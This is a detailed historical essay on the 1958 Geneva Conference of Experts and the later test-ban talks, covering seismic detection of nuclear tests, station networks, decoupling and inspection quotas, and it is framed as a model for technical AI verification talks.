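# The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts as a Model for Technical AI Verification Talks

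## Why scientists met before the diplomats

The Conference of Experts was a meeting of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists in Geneva, from 1 July to 21 August 1958, on how to detect violations of a proposed ban on nuclear weapon tests. The scientists were to establish what instruments and inspectors could check, and governments would then negotiate a treaty on that basis. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, count it as the first time a group of scientists received a negotiating task of its own under the heading of a technical study. Talks on artificial intelligence (AI) verification, which means checking whether a state or developer keeps an agreed rule about AI, could follow the same order. How good a guide the 1958 conference is depends partly on why the scientists met first and what their governments expected them to do.

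### Fallout, and the quarrel over what came first

Public alarm about nuclear testing began to grow after 1 March 1954, when the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb with a yield of 15 megatons at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. (Yield is the energy of an explosion, given in kilotons, or thousands of tons of TNT; a megaton is a thousand kilotons.) Fallout spread over some 7,000 square miles and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. In April 1954 India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a standstill in testing. By January 1958 more than 9,000 scientists from 43 countries had signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition to stop testing. Edward Teller, a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory and a leading opponent of a ban, answered that cigarettes shortened lives far more than fallout did.

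The governments disagreed about whether a test ban or controls should come first. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the Soviet Union wanted testing to stop first, arguing that inspection without a treaty would help American spies. The United States wanted controls before it signed anything because it feared that a closed society could test in secret and pull ahead. The Western powers also refused to accept a test ban unless it was part of a larger package that would end the production of nuclear material for weapons.

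The Soviet position changed on 14 June 1957, at United Nations disarmament talks in London, when the Soviet delegation offered to accept a two- to three-year halt in testing and control posts (staffed stations with instruments for detecting nuclear explosions) on Soviet territory. Britain had already proposed that a committee of technical experts study how to supervise a limit on tests. Richards and Zavales write that the Soviet side accepted technical working groups, but Jacobson and Stein, who worked from the conference records, write that it refused them until governments had agreed on the length and conditions of a halt. Jacobson and Stein are probably right, because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave much the same reason when he turned down technical studies in April 1958.

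That autumn the Western powers pushed their package through the UN General Assembly, and the Soviet Union announced that it would no longer take part in the UN Disarmament Commission because it objected to the commission's make-up. By early 1958 the two sides had no agreed forum for negotiations.

### One underground explosion

On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton test inside a Nevada mesa, 800 feet from the nearest open air. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products below ground. The United States wanted to avoid the delays of 1956, when test managers had waited up to three weeks at a time for a wind that would carry fallout somewhere acceptable. But a test without fallout is also much harder to detect. An explosion in the air produces sound waves, a radio pulse and radioactive debris, while a deeply buried one produces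 only seismic waves, as an earthquake does.

Rainier had a seismic magnitude of 4.2. Seismic magnitude is a logarithmic measure of the size of an earthquake or explosion, based on its seismic waves; each whole step up means ground motion ten times as large. Earthquakes with waves comparable to Rainier's happen about ten times a day around the world, so the experts had to separate detection (noticing that an event has happened) from identification (telling whether it was an explosion or something natural).

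Even detection was a problem. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, announced that instruments had detected Rainier no more than 250 miles away. After an outcry from scientists, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres (about 2,300 miles), based on a record from Alaska. Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan record contains numerous signals of about the same size within 24 hours. An analyst who did not know when to look might well have missed the one from Rainier.

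The best clue for telling an explosion from an earthquake was first motion, meaning whether the ground at a station first moves up or down when a seismic wave arrives. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every station. An earthquake usually moves it up at some stations and down at others. Background noise hides the first motion of small events, so identifying them requires an on-site inspection, a visit by inspectors to the place where the suspicious event occurred. In 1958, the only conclusive proof of a buried test was radioactive material from the explosion, which only an inspection could find. At Rainier, investigators needed more than two months to find any, even though they knew exactly where the bomb had been.

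A great deal therefore depended on the threshold, meaning the size of event above which a system works reliably, or above which a treaty applies. More stations lower it, but no feasible number would have brought it to zero. In the spring of 1958, Harrison Brown of the California Institute of Technology thought ten stations on Soviet soil would be enough. His colleague Frank Press, a seismologist, thought even a hundred might miss some explosions of 2 kilotons or more. Jacobson and Stein attributed most of the spread in such estimates to uncertainty about the threshold.

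### The Bethe panel

In January 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, warned the National Security Council that nuclear testing was badly hurting the United States in propaganda. The President's science adviser, James Killian, offered a study, and a panel under the Cornell physicist Hans Bethe had about two months to write it. Its members came from the weapons laboratories, the military, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA, and none was a seismologist.

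Richards and Zavales give what became the usual account of the panel's findings. They report its conclusion that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. They also say that the panel had data from only one underground test, Rainier, and that Teller complained it had completely ignored deliberate evasion. The panel's own text, now largely declassified, confirms that it relied on Rainier but contradicts much of the rest of this account.

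The conclusions in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* call for about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, immediate access for mobile teams to any suspect area, and the right to fly over parts of both countries on certain occasions. It is unclear where the figure of 24 came from, although the CIA's member argued that far fewer stations would be enough to deter cheating. Dulles told reporters in April that more than 24 would be needed.

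Lay (1958), the council's executive secretary, circulated the full report in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. According to its appendices, some 2,500 shocks each year in the two countries were at least as strong as the signal of a 1-kiloton explosion. The network could identify about 88 per cent of them as earthquakes, which left 300 that might be bombs. At 5 kilotons, 35 unidentified shocks were left. The one-kiloton claim therefore held for detection, but identifying explosions of that size meant sending inspectors out on most days of the year.

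Those counts depended on the panel's assumption that ground motion rises as the yield to the power 1.2, a rule drawn from quarry blasts, although theory suggested a power of 0.5. For an explosion ten times as large as Rainier, the quarry rule gives a signal about 16 times as strong, and the theory gives one about 3 times as strong. If the quarry rule overstated the signal, a 5-kiloton test would look like a smaller earthquake. Smaller earthquakes are more common, so there would be more than 35 doubtful events a year. Bethe and Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist, wrote that experiments to settle the relation were "urgently needed".

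Teller's complaint was wrong as stated, because Bethe and Brown had covered concealment in an appendix. They estimated that soft ground or a large excavated cavity might weaken the signal tenfold. A 10-kiloton test could then look like a 1-kiloton test and, with more difficulty, a 50-kiloton test could look like a 5-kiloton one. Teller could more fairly have complained that they had no experiments to support these estimates, and that the figures of 300 and 35 were based on the strength of each event's signal, which would understate the yield of a muffled bomb.

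Bethe's panel could not agree whether a halt in testing would be a net military gain for the United States. According to Jacobson and Stein, the National Security Council spent 45 minutes on the panel's report, about five of them on detection. The President's Science Advisory Committee, of which Bethe was also a member, advised that the country could risk a halt once it had finished its 1958 tests.

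### Two readings of one sentence

By then the Soviet Union had taken the initiative. On 31 March 1958, nine days after finishing an intense series of tests, it announced that it would stop testing but would feel free to resume if the other nuclear powers continued. The United States was about to begin its own series. Khrushchev wrote to President Eisenhower on 4 April asking him to stop too, and mentioned the "necessary" international control.

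On 8 April Eisenhower (1958) took up that word in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* He asked what was necessary and why technicians from both sides should not start work on the answer at once. He had not decided how much he was offering. On the telephone that day, he and Dulles discussed whether it meant studying the control of tests without also studying the control of weapons production. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchange, Eisenhower called the matter "not an easy one". Dulles thought the Soviets were extremely unlikely to accept.

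Khrushchev refused on 22 April, arguing that experts could contribute nothing until governments had agreed. Six days later Eisenhower tried again in a second *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1958), writing that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect".

Soviet officials took Eisenhower's letter to mean that a treaty was certain and the experts' meeting was a formality. American officials saw the studies as a test of whether a treaty was feasible. The letter supports both readings. Eisenhower wrote that, with the practicalities worked out, an agreement could begin to operate very soon after ratification, which reads like preparation for something already decided. But he had just asked whether a common understanding of the "feasibility of detection" would not help the two sides reach agreement, and he closed the subject by saying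 the studies were "without prejudice" to either side's position.

Some of the ambiguity came from haste. The State Department drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission, and nobody had worked out what the United States would do if Khrushchev agreed. Dulles had his own use for the studies. In a State Department record from that April, he observed that the disarmament package could be broken up and that technical studies were "a practical way of making a start".

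Khrushchev accepted the proposal on 9 May. Time magazine quoted him as having "serious doubts" but being "prepared to try out" the idea. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* of 24 May 1958, Eisenhower asked for experts chosen for their competence, to get "scientific, not political, conclusions", and for a final report in about sixty days. On 10 June, in a letter that Hansard (1958) reprints, he described the subject of the talks as violations of a "possible agreement". Moscow still insisted that agreement among the experts would commit governments to stop testing, which Washington denied. In Geneva the Soviet delegation tried to add a halt in testing to the conference's business. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western delegations kept to a technical agenda.

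### Who went, and with what instructions

Each side drew its experts from four countries, giving the Soviet Union the equality it had failed to get at the United Nations. The three American members were all physicists. James Fisk, the chairman, was a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories; Robert Bacher taught at the California Institute of Technology; Ernest Lawrence directed the University of California Radiation Laboratory. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Teller, and put forward Lawrence when others objected. Killian recommended Fisk, who had a reputation for neutrality on a test ban, and Bacher, who mildly favoured one. American officials evidently expected the experts' opinions to influence the technical work, since they balanced those opinions so carefully.

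The United States took less care over diplomacy. The State Department sent three junior officers, aged 28, 33 and 43, as advisers. The geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, but its full members included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior Foreign Ministry diplomat who had served in the wartime embassy in Washington and at the founding conference of the United Nations. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but Jacobson and Stein write that the other participants could see he did much to settle the Eastern position. He later led the Soviet side in the test-ban talks.

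In early June, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles told Fisk, Bacher and Lawrence that their mission was purely technical. They were not to reach political conclusions or judge whether a system with a given capability would be sufficient. Washington would decide that, giving their views heavy weight. Dulles did not think the system had to be perfect, and said one that made cheating an unacceptable risk for the Soviet Union might be enough. Fisk gave him a draft list of topics to send to Moscow, which included whether a 50-kiloton underground test could be made to look like a 10-kiloton or 1-kiloton test.

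The division of labour was clear on paper, but the administration had not done its part. Scientists had urged it to decide how large an undetected explosion it could tolerate, and it had not named a figure. Without one, the delegates could work out what a given network would detect, but they had no technical grounds for recommending one network over another. They did have one plainly political instruction, which was to ask for a "worldwide" network without naming China. Any system had to cover the Chinese mainland, but the United States did not recognise its government. Dulles told reporters on 10 June that he foresaw no need for political guidance. The delegation reported home every day of the conference, and the State Department never told it what position to take.

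## The conference and the control system it designed

The delegates spent the first days of the conference on a Soviet demand that the West promise in advance to halt testing. When the West refused, the Soviet delegates asked for a day's delay, apparently to get instructions, and then dropped the demand. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth counts 30 sessions. The experts agreed first on what each detection method could do, then on the equipment it needed, and only then on a complete system of control posts and inspections. The order mattered because a rule for reading seismic records that they accepted in July largely determined how many posts they recommended in August.

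Much of what follows comes from Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, written for intelligence officers. Scoville took part in the conference and had been the CIA's member of the Bethe panel. He records the bargaining in detail but tends to present Soviet changes of position as concessions to sound Western science.

### Sound, debris and radio

A nuclear explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave that instruments can pick up far away. The experts agreed that enough listening posts could detect and locate a one-kiloton explosion at altitudes up to 30 kilometres, or perhaps 50. Sound carries even better in the oceans, where instruments can detect small explosions 10,000 kilometres away. Meteor falls, volcanic eruptions and undersea disturbances occasionally produce similar signals, so sound alone cannot prove that a test took place.

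The Soviet delegates had calculated the range of the acoustic method from theory and drafted conclusions based on those figures. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real nuclear tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. After some argument, the Soviet side accepted the Western draft with minor changes.

Radioactive debris is better proof, because no natural event produces a fresh mixture of fission products. Control posts 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could collect fallout from a one-kiloton explosion at an altitude of up to 10 kilometres, but only 5 to 20 days afterwards, and its location would be quite uncertain. An aircraft that already had a rough location could collect samples within two to five days and determine the time and place of the explosion closely. The experts expected the method to improve the longer the world went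 without tests.

The Soviet delegates argued that aircraft were unnecessary and expensive. The West had collected good early samples by air but had struggled to get reliable ones on the ground. It pressed the Soviet delegates for data showing that ground posts were enough. Scoville writes that they never produced any, and he attributes their resistance to fear of spying. After several weeks they accepted sampling flights over national territory. Each country would use its own aircraft on routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board.

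Scoville called this concession "strong proof" that the Soviet side would give way to a sound technical position if the West held to it. American telegrams from the time suggest another cause as well. On 25 July Fisk told Washington in *Telegram Denuc 103 From Geneva* that the Russians wanted an early agreement to stop testing. He thought Fedorov's instructions had changed during the meeting, and that Soviet worry about a fourth country acquiring nuclear weapons might be part of the reason. A day later Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote in *Telegram 248 From Moscow* that the Soviets expected a favourable report to put irresistible pressure on the West to accept a test ban. He added that they had given up nothing vital to their internal security and that the West had not really asked them to.

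The acoustic case is the better example of evidence changing minds, because the Soviet position changed soon after new data appeared, on a point with little political weight. On aircraft, by contrast, the Western side had presented its argument weeks before the Soviet side changed its position, and the decision probably came from Moscow.

The third method detects the radio pulse created by gamma rays from an explosion on or above the ground. Receivers can pick up this pulse at great distances, but lightning creates pulses too, and the two are hard to tell apart beyond about 1,000 kilometres. The Soviet delegates argued from theory that machines could distinguish them. They had no data to support this, but Scoville thought their technical position was stronger on this method than on any other.

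The two sides never settled whether a violator could suppress the radio pulse by shielding the bomb to keep its gamma rays from escaping. An American scientist said that shielding had worked in a shallow underground explosion. The Soviet delegates asked how much earth had covered the bomb, and they found the answer, 75 feet, very funny. The Americans later presented data showing that even a bomb on a tower could be shielded, but the Soviet side never fully accepted the idea and tended to ridicule it. The argument lasted almost to the end of the conference, and the final record mentions shielding without making the technical facts clear. Scoville blamed this on the poor choice of the first example.

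Explosions above 30 to 50 kilometres got no recommended method at all, because neither side showed any experience of detecting them. The experts discussed three possibilities:

- Satellites could detect gamma rays and neutrons from hundreds of thousands of kilometres away, but a violator might shield the explosion, and nobody knew enough about background cosmic radiation.
- Observers on the ground could look for light from the explosion and a glow in the upper atmosphere, but not through cloud.
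- Radio equipment could measure the extra ionisation (electrically charged particles) in the upper atmosphere, but an unknown number of natural events might have the same effect.

The Soviet side favoured satellites, while the West wanted to give the radio equipment equal weight. Scoville thought the Soviets feared that the radio equipment would be used to gather intelligence. One Saturday the delegates met to settle the wording, which should have taken a few minutes, but they argued from ten in the morning until after eight in the evening. At the next session the West agreed to give satellites some preference, with no recommendation for either method. Fedorov complained that his delegation had spent all Sunday writing papers to refute the Western position.

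### First motion and the rule of five stations

The Soviet delegates first argued that they could work out the seismic signal of an underground nuclear explosion from the theory of TNT blasts. According to Scoville, they gradually came to accept, from the American records of the Rainier test, that distinguishing explosions from earthquakes was harder than they had assumed.

To tell explosions from earthquakes, the experts relied on the direction in which the ground first moves when the P-wave arrives. The P-wave is the fastest seismic wave, so it reaches a distant station first. Like sound in air, it travels by squeezing and stretching the material in its path. An explosion squeezes the rock on all sides, so the first motion should be upward at every station. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slip past each other, squeezing the rock in some directions and stretching it in others, so the first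 motion is upward at some stations and downward at others.

A clear downward first motion at even one station therefore identifies an event as an earthquake rather than an explosion. First motion can't confirm an explosion, because an earthquake can also produce upward motion at every station if they all happen to lie in directions where it squeezed the rock.

With more stations, at least one is more likely to record the downward movement. If an earthquake had an even chance of moving the ground up or down at each station, one station would be enough to rule out an explosion for half of all earthquakes, and five stations would be enough for 31 out of 32. Real stations do less well because neighbouring ones tend to record the same direction. The experts agreed that identifying 90 per cent of earthquakes required at least five stations to receive a signal strong enough to show the first motion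 clearly.

This rule tied the number of stations to the size of explosion the system was meant to detect. A smaller explosion produces a weaker signal, which background noise hides at a shorter distance. The system then needs stations closer together to get five clear records, and halving their spacing takes four times as many stations.

### From 650 stations to 170

At Soviet insistence, the experts had discussed every method in terms of explosions as small as one kiloton, although the West had also wanted to consider systems reliable only for larger ones. Fedorov then proposed just 100 to 110 control posts. According to Richards and Zavales, he had spaced them to detect atmospheric tests by sound and expected the world's existing earthquake stations to detect underground tests.

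This was too few under the rule both sides had accepted. Five of the posts would never get a clear first motion from a one-kiloton explosion. The Western delegates estimated that existing stations could identify only 5 per cent of events of one kiloton and above, and half of those of 5 kilotons and above. They also objected that a country running its own stations could cheat by switching a few wires, which would reverse the recorded direction of the first motion and make an explosion look like an earthquake.

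Harold Brown, the Livermore physicist from the Bethe panel, and Richard Latter of the RAND Corporation calculated that the rule required about 650 stations worldwide to identify 90 per cent of events of one kiloton and above. The West presented this as a report, not a formal proposal, and Fedorov indicated that the Soviet Union would not accept such a system. The experts later suggested 30 specialists for each post, and at that rate the system would have needed almost 20,000.

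Richards and Zavales credit Sir William Penney, head of the British delegation, with a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts. Scoville writes that the Western delegation suggested designing the system for 5 kilotons and above, and that the Eastern side agreed. Such a system needed 160 to 170 posts by Western criteria and 130 by Soviet criteria. The accounts differ on who proposed the compromise but are compatible, since Penney belonged to the Western team and Scoville usually describes the team as a whole.

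The American diplomat Henry Villard reported on 14 August, in *Telegram Denuc 163 From Geneva*, that Fedorov was leaving the number of posts until last. The Soviet side accepted the Western figure just before the conference closed a week later. Washington had never told its delegates how large a hidden test it could tolerate, so the choice of 5 kilotons probably depended more on how many posts Moscow would accept than on any judgement of military risk.

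The resulting network became known as the Geneva system. It would have 100 to 110 posts on continents, 20 on large islands and 40 on small ones, plus about ten ships to cover empty stretches of ocean. Posts would be about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake regions and up to 1,700 kilometres apart in parts of the continents with fewer earthquakes. Every land post would use all four detection methods, which the Soviet side strongly favoured and the West thought difficult. Between 15 and 20 posts would be on Soviet territory, whereas the Bethe panel had wanted about 70 in the Soviet Union and China together.

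### What the system could and could not do

In theory, the Geneva system would identify at least 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving between 20 and 100 events a year unidentified. The range is wide because the Soviet estimate was 20 and the American one 100, according to Richards and Zavales. If exactly 10 per cent went unidentified, these estimates imply a total of 200 to 1,000 events of that size a year.

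A real underground test would be among those unidentified events, and inspectors would have to find it. The seismic records would locate the event to within a radius of about five miles, leaving nearly 80 square miles to search for recently used tunnels, excavations or instruments. If inspectors found a likely spot, they might still have to drill many hundreds of feet to reach radioactive material.

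Smaller tests were a much harder problem. According to Barth, the experts estimated that about 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The system would detect underground explosions of that size but could distinguish only a small percentage of them from earthquakes. The experts proposed inspecting some of the smaller events at random, and Scoville argued that a violator could then never feel secure. But if inspectors visited 100 out of 10,000 events, they would have about a 1 per cent chance of visiting the site of a given test, which is a weak deterrent unless other intelligence helps to choose the sites.

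The experts nevertheless concluded that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible, "with the capabilities and limitations indicated". On 28 August the Soviet and American governments both asked the United Nations to circulate the 53-page text, which it issued as *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, the experts also wrote that the system, with on-site inspection, could detect and identify explosions "including low-yield explosions (1-5 kt)". This claim was a fair summary for tests in the air, but for underground tests it depended almost entirely on the inspections, and a reader of the conclusions alone could easily miss that.

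The seismic findings also rested on a single underground nuclear explosion, Rainier. Teller's later complaint that the experts had not discussed deliberate evasion was too sweeping, because they had argued at length about shielding and had considered false seismic records. But Scoville's account does not mention muffling an underground explosion, although Fisk's June draft list of topics had included making a 50-kiloton test look like a much smaller one.

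### Soviet intentions and the right to inspect

Many American delegates arrived in Geneva suspecting that the Soviet Union meant to test in secret while a ban held back the West. Scoville writes that every Western representative he spoke to changed his mind. He noticed that the Soviet delegates fought hardest over foreign observers, flights and access to their territory, but made major concessions on all three. They had also pressed for a system that worked down to one kiloton. He reasoned that if they had planned to cheat, they would have been quicker to accept a less sensitive one.

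The argument from concessions is the more convincing of the two. The Soviet side gave up little by asking for a one-kiloton system while it was offering only 100 posts, and the request supported its claim that a ban on all tests would be easy to police. Scoville also predicted that Moscow would openly break an agreement rather than risk being caught violating it. The Soviet Union did announce in August 1961 that it would resume testing, a day before it began, but no treaty was in force, so this supports his prediction only weakly.

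Scoville thought the system could deter secret tests above one kiloton, provided that a treaty protected the principle of inspection. The Soviet delegates had put off committing to inspections in writing until the conclusions on the control system. The experts did not settle who would order an inspection. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to one. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member, which would have let a country block an inspection of its own test.

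Fedorov raised the related question of who would run the system. According to Villard, he asked the West on 14 August to recognise the need for "parity" in the governing body, and said that nobody could set up a control organisation until the two sides had settled this. Fisk replied that his delegation could not discuss the matter under any circumstances.

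## How the findings came apart in the test-ban talks

On 22 August 1958, the day after the Conference of Experts closed, President Eisenhower proposed that treaty talks begin on 31 October. He offered to stop American tests for a year from that date if the Soviet Union also stopped testing, and to extend the halt if work on the control system and other disarmament measures went well. Khrushchev criticised the conditions but accepted the date. All three nuclear powers then tested intensively until the autumn.

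The experts' seismic findings rested on a single underground explosion, Rainier, and nobody could set off another to check them during the moratorium that followed, which lasted almost three years. The only new evidence came from a test series that the United States had finished the day before the talks opened.

### Two more explosions

That series, Hardtack II, included eight underground explosions in Nevada, but only two produced useful seismic data: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19. Government scientists first analysed the records in late November, and neither they nor the Western diplomats they briefed thought the results very significant. They changed their minds after further review, and on 5 January 1959 the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that the Geneva system's threshold for identifying 90 per cent of events was about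 20 kilotons, not 5.

The new data had led American seismologists to conclude that Rainier's magnitude was 4.06 rather than 4.25. The seven stations used for the old figure had given unusually high readings, and analysts had ignored three others nearby that recorded nothing. The seismologists also concluded that first motion was harder to read than the experts had assumed, because it had to be three times as strong as the background noise rather than twice.

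Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told a Senate subcommittee that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. The experts had estimated 20 to 100. Romney placed at least 100 of these earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China. Richards and Zavales give his upper estimate for the two countries as 500, while Jacobson and Stein give it as 600.

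The change in Rainier's magnitude explains only a small part of this increase. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a correction of 0.19 adds about 50 per cent. Most of the rest probably came from the problems with first motion. If the Geneva system could identify hardly any earthquakes at 5 kilotons, instead of 90 per cent of them, the number of doubtful events would rise almost tenfold even if the number of earthquakes stayed the same.

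Tsarapkin accused the West of trying to wreck the talks and would not discuss the data. Two Soviet scientists, writing in Pravda, correctly pointed out that the change in Rainier's magnitude was smaller than the margin of error of ±0.4. The same uncertainty applied to the figure the experts had used in 1958.

### The big hole

Edward Teller, by then director of the Livermore laboratory, had meanwhile asked scientists there and at the RAND Corporation to look for ways to evade the Geneva system. They considered setting off a bomb inside a porous container like an eggshell, or in one that could expand like a lung. The idea that lasted came from Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, who proposed weakening an explosion's seismic signal by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. This became known as decoupling.

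A bomb packed tightly into rock crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back, and the wave is much weaker. Latter calculated that this could reduce the signal by a factor of 300. For a 10-kiloton bomb, the cavity would have to be a sphere 360 feet across and 3,000 feet underground. About 24 million cubic feet of rock would have to be removed secretly.

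The government kept the theory of decoupling secret until December 1959, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. For most of that year, Americans argued in public about the Hardtack data, while many of the scientists and officials involved were more worried about decoupling.

Teller's charge that the Conference of Experts had ignored evasion was also wrong about cavities. The experts had considered the danger but dismissed it because of a mistaken calculation. Jacobson and Stein report that Hans Bethe presented a paper there concluding that large cavities would not muffle the signal from an explosion. He later admitted that his calculations were "not correct".

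Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend time and money on ways to evade it. They had reason to be suspicious, since Teller opposed a test ban and wanted to show that the control system was inadequate. But his motives had no bearing on whether a cavity would muffle an explosion, and a control system that nobody has tried to defeat gives little assurance. The better Soviet objection was that nobody had shown decoupling would work in practice.

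### The Berkner panel's improvements

In late December 1958 the President's science adviser, James Killian, asked a group under the physicist Lloyd Berkner how to restore the Geneva system's capability without adding staffed posts. In its first report, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), usually called the Berkner panel, recommended four measures:

- Each post could have 100 seismometers instead of 10, which would make signals 1.5 to 2.5 times as strong relative to the noise.
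- Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart could fill the gaps between posts in earthquake regions. About nine of them would record a clear first motion from a one-kiloton explosion.
- Seismometers in holes several thousand feet deep might improve the detection of small signals about tenfold.
- Analysts could study surface waves, which travel along the ground rather than through the Earth's interior. The panel estimated conservatively that these would identify a quarter of the earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion.

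The unmanned stations were the most promising option but would have been hard to negotiate. Each control post in an earthquake region would have needed 35 of them, and someone would have had to visit every station each month or two.

In March the panel estimated how many earthquakes worldwide the Geneva system would fail to identify each year. The improved system in the panel's table did not include the unmanned stations.

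| Size of equivalent explosion | Geneva system, after Hardtack II | With improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kilotons and above | 1,500 | 300 |
| 10 kilotons and above | 400 | 40 |
| 20 kilotons and above | 60 | 15 |

These figures did not account for decoupling. The panel had left it out of the January report, and in March said only that decoupling could weaken a signal "by a factor of ten or more". Richards and Zavales treat this as a less pessimistic estimate than Latter's. But Jacobson and Stein write that Latter gave the panel his figure of 300, that Bethe suggested 700, and that the published wording was a grossly misleading understatement. "Ten or more" is a minimum, so the panel did not necessarily reject the higher figures.

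### Technical Working Group II

For most of 1959, the Soviet Union refused to let scientists re-examine the seismic evidence. It agreed in November, and Technical Working Group II met in Geneva from 25 November to 18 December. James Fisk and Yevgeni Fedorov again led the American and Soviet scientists.

The Soviet scientists argued that the Hardtack II data could not be used to judge the Geneva system because the seismometers were not the kind the experts had specified in 1958. In the second week the delegates discovered that the English and Russian texts of the 1958 report specified different instruments. The Americans quickly built a seismometer to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one like those used for Hardtack II. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the new instrument recorded the first motion much less clearly than the other. The Soviet delegation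 still would not accept the Hardtack II data.

The dispute over the "shadow zone" had more substance. Between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, seismic waves are weak because a layer deep in the Earth bends them away from the surface. The Americans included stations in this zone when they averaged the readings for the Logan and Blanca tests, which lowered the magnitudes. The Soviet scientists left those stations out and got higher magnitudes. A higher magnitude meant fewer earthquakes were as strong as a given explosion, so the Soviet scientists concluded that telling explosions from earthquakes was easier than the experts had thought in 1958.

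Later measurements suggest that each side was partly right. A formula published in 1981 for the Nevada test site gives a magnitude of 4.1 for an explosion of Rainier's size, close to the American revision. It gives about 4.5 for Logan and 5.0 for Blanca, compared with American estimates of 4.4 and 4.8. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in April 1960 that the issue had probably received too much emphasis. Good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand, and the uncertainty about the rest of the world was larger than the Hardtack correction.

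Bethe and Latter presented decoupling in the second week. Bethe recalled that "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole" and that he was embarrassed to imply they would cheat on such a scale. The Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but said there was no proof that decoupling would work in practice. Small British experiments with TNT tended to support the theory.

The two sides also failed to agree on which events inspectors could visit. According to the Americans, the Soviet criteria would have classified Logan and Blanca as earthquakes. Fedorov replied that the American criteria left most recorded events open to suspicion.

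The group's report had four annexes. One listed agreed technical improvements, and the other three gave the views of the American, British and Soviet delegations. Barth describes the scientists as divided along national lines over instruments, theories and data. That description fits the Americans and the Soviets, but the British sided with the Americans on everything except magnitudes and the number of earthquakes. This suggests that the evidence on those two points was ambiguous.

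### What magnitude 4.75 meant

In February 1960 the United States proposed a treaty that would ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union accepted this threshold in March, provided that all sides also observed a moratorium on smaller tests. The yield this would allow depends on how magnitude (*m*) is related to yield in kilotons (*Y*). Romney was apparently using this formula at the time:

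*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

Setting *m* to 4.75 gives log *Y* = 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275, or about 19 kilotons. The 1981 formula for Nevada is

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

which gives log *Y* = 0.83 / 0.81 = 1.025, or 10.6 kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, seismologists reported in 1992 that

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

so log *Y* = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4, and the yield is only 2.5 kilotons. The treaty would have let the United States test bombs in Nevada four times as large as those the Soviet Union could test in Kazakhstan.

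The site matters because the rock around the bomb determines how much of the energy becomes seismic waves. American scientists later found that loose, dry sediment gave a signal one-seventh as strong as tuff, the volcanic rock used for the Nevada tests, and one-fourteenth as strong as granite. The rock along the waves' path also matters, because some regions absorb much more of the energy than others.

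An early sign of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia. They reported a signal as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion would produce under Rainier's conditions. Latter refused to believe it without more details, but Richards and Zavales find the figure plausible. The Americans got their own evidence in December 1961 from Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in New Mexico salt. They had expected a weaker signal than the same explosion would give in tuff, but Gnome's signal was significantly stronger than that of Logan, a larger bomb.

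Gnome also showed that an inspection rule could miss a nuclear explosion. The depth estimated from seismic records was about 130 kilometres, but the true depth was about 350 metres. Under criteria the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960, the explosion would have counted as an earthquake and been exempt from inspection.

### Twenty inspections or three

The idea of a fixed yearly quota of inspections seems to have come from Fedorov. In early 1959 he told the British delegate, David Ormsby-Gore, that Moscow could accept inspections more easily if it knew how many to expect, and mentioned figures from about three to more than twenty. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, took the idea to Khrushchev, who adopted it in April. A quota would also remove the need for a Soviet veto over each inspection.

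The American proposal of February 1960 would have allowed inspections of 30 per cent of unidentified events above the threshold, or about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. If inspectors chose events at random and always found the evidence when they visited the site of a test, a country that tested once would have a 70 per cent chance of escaping detection. Its chance of escaping every time would fall to 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7) after two tests, 17 per cent after five and 3 per cent after ten.

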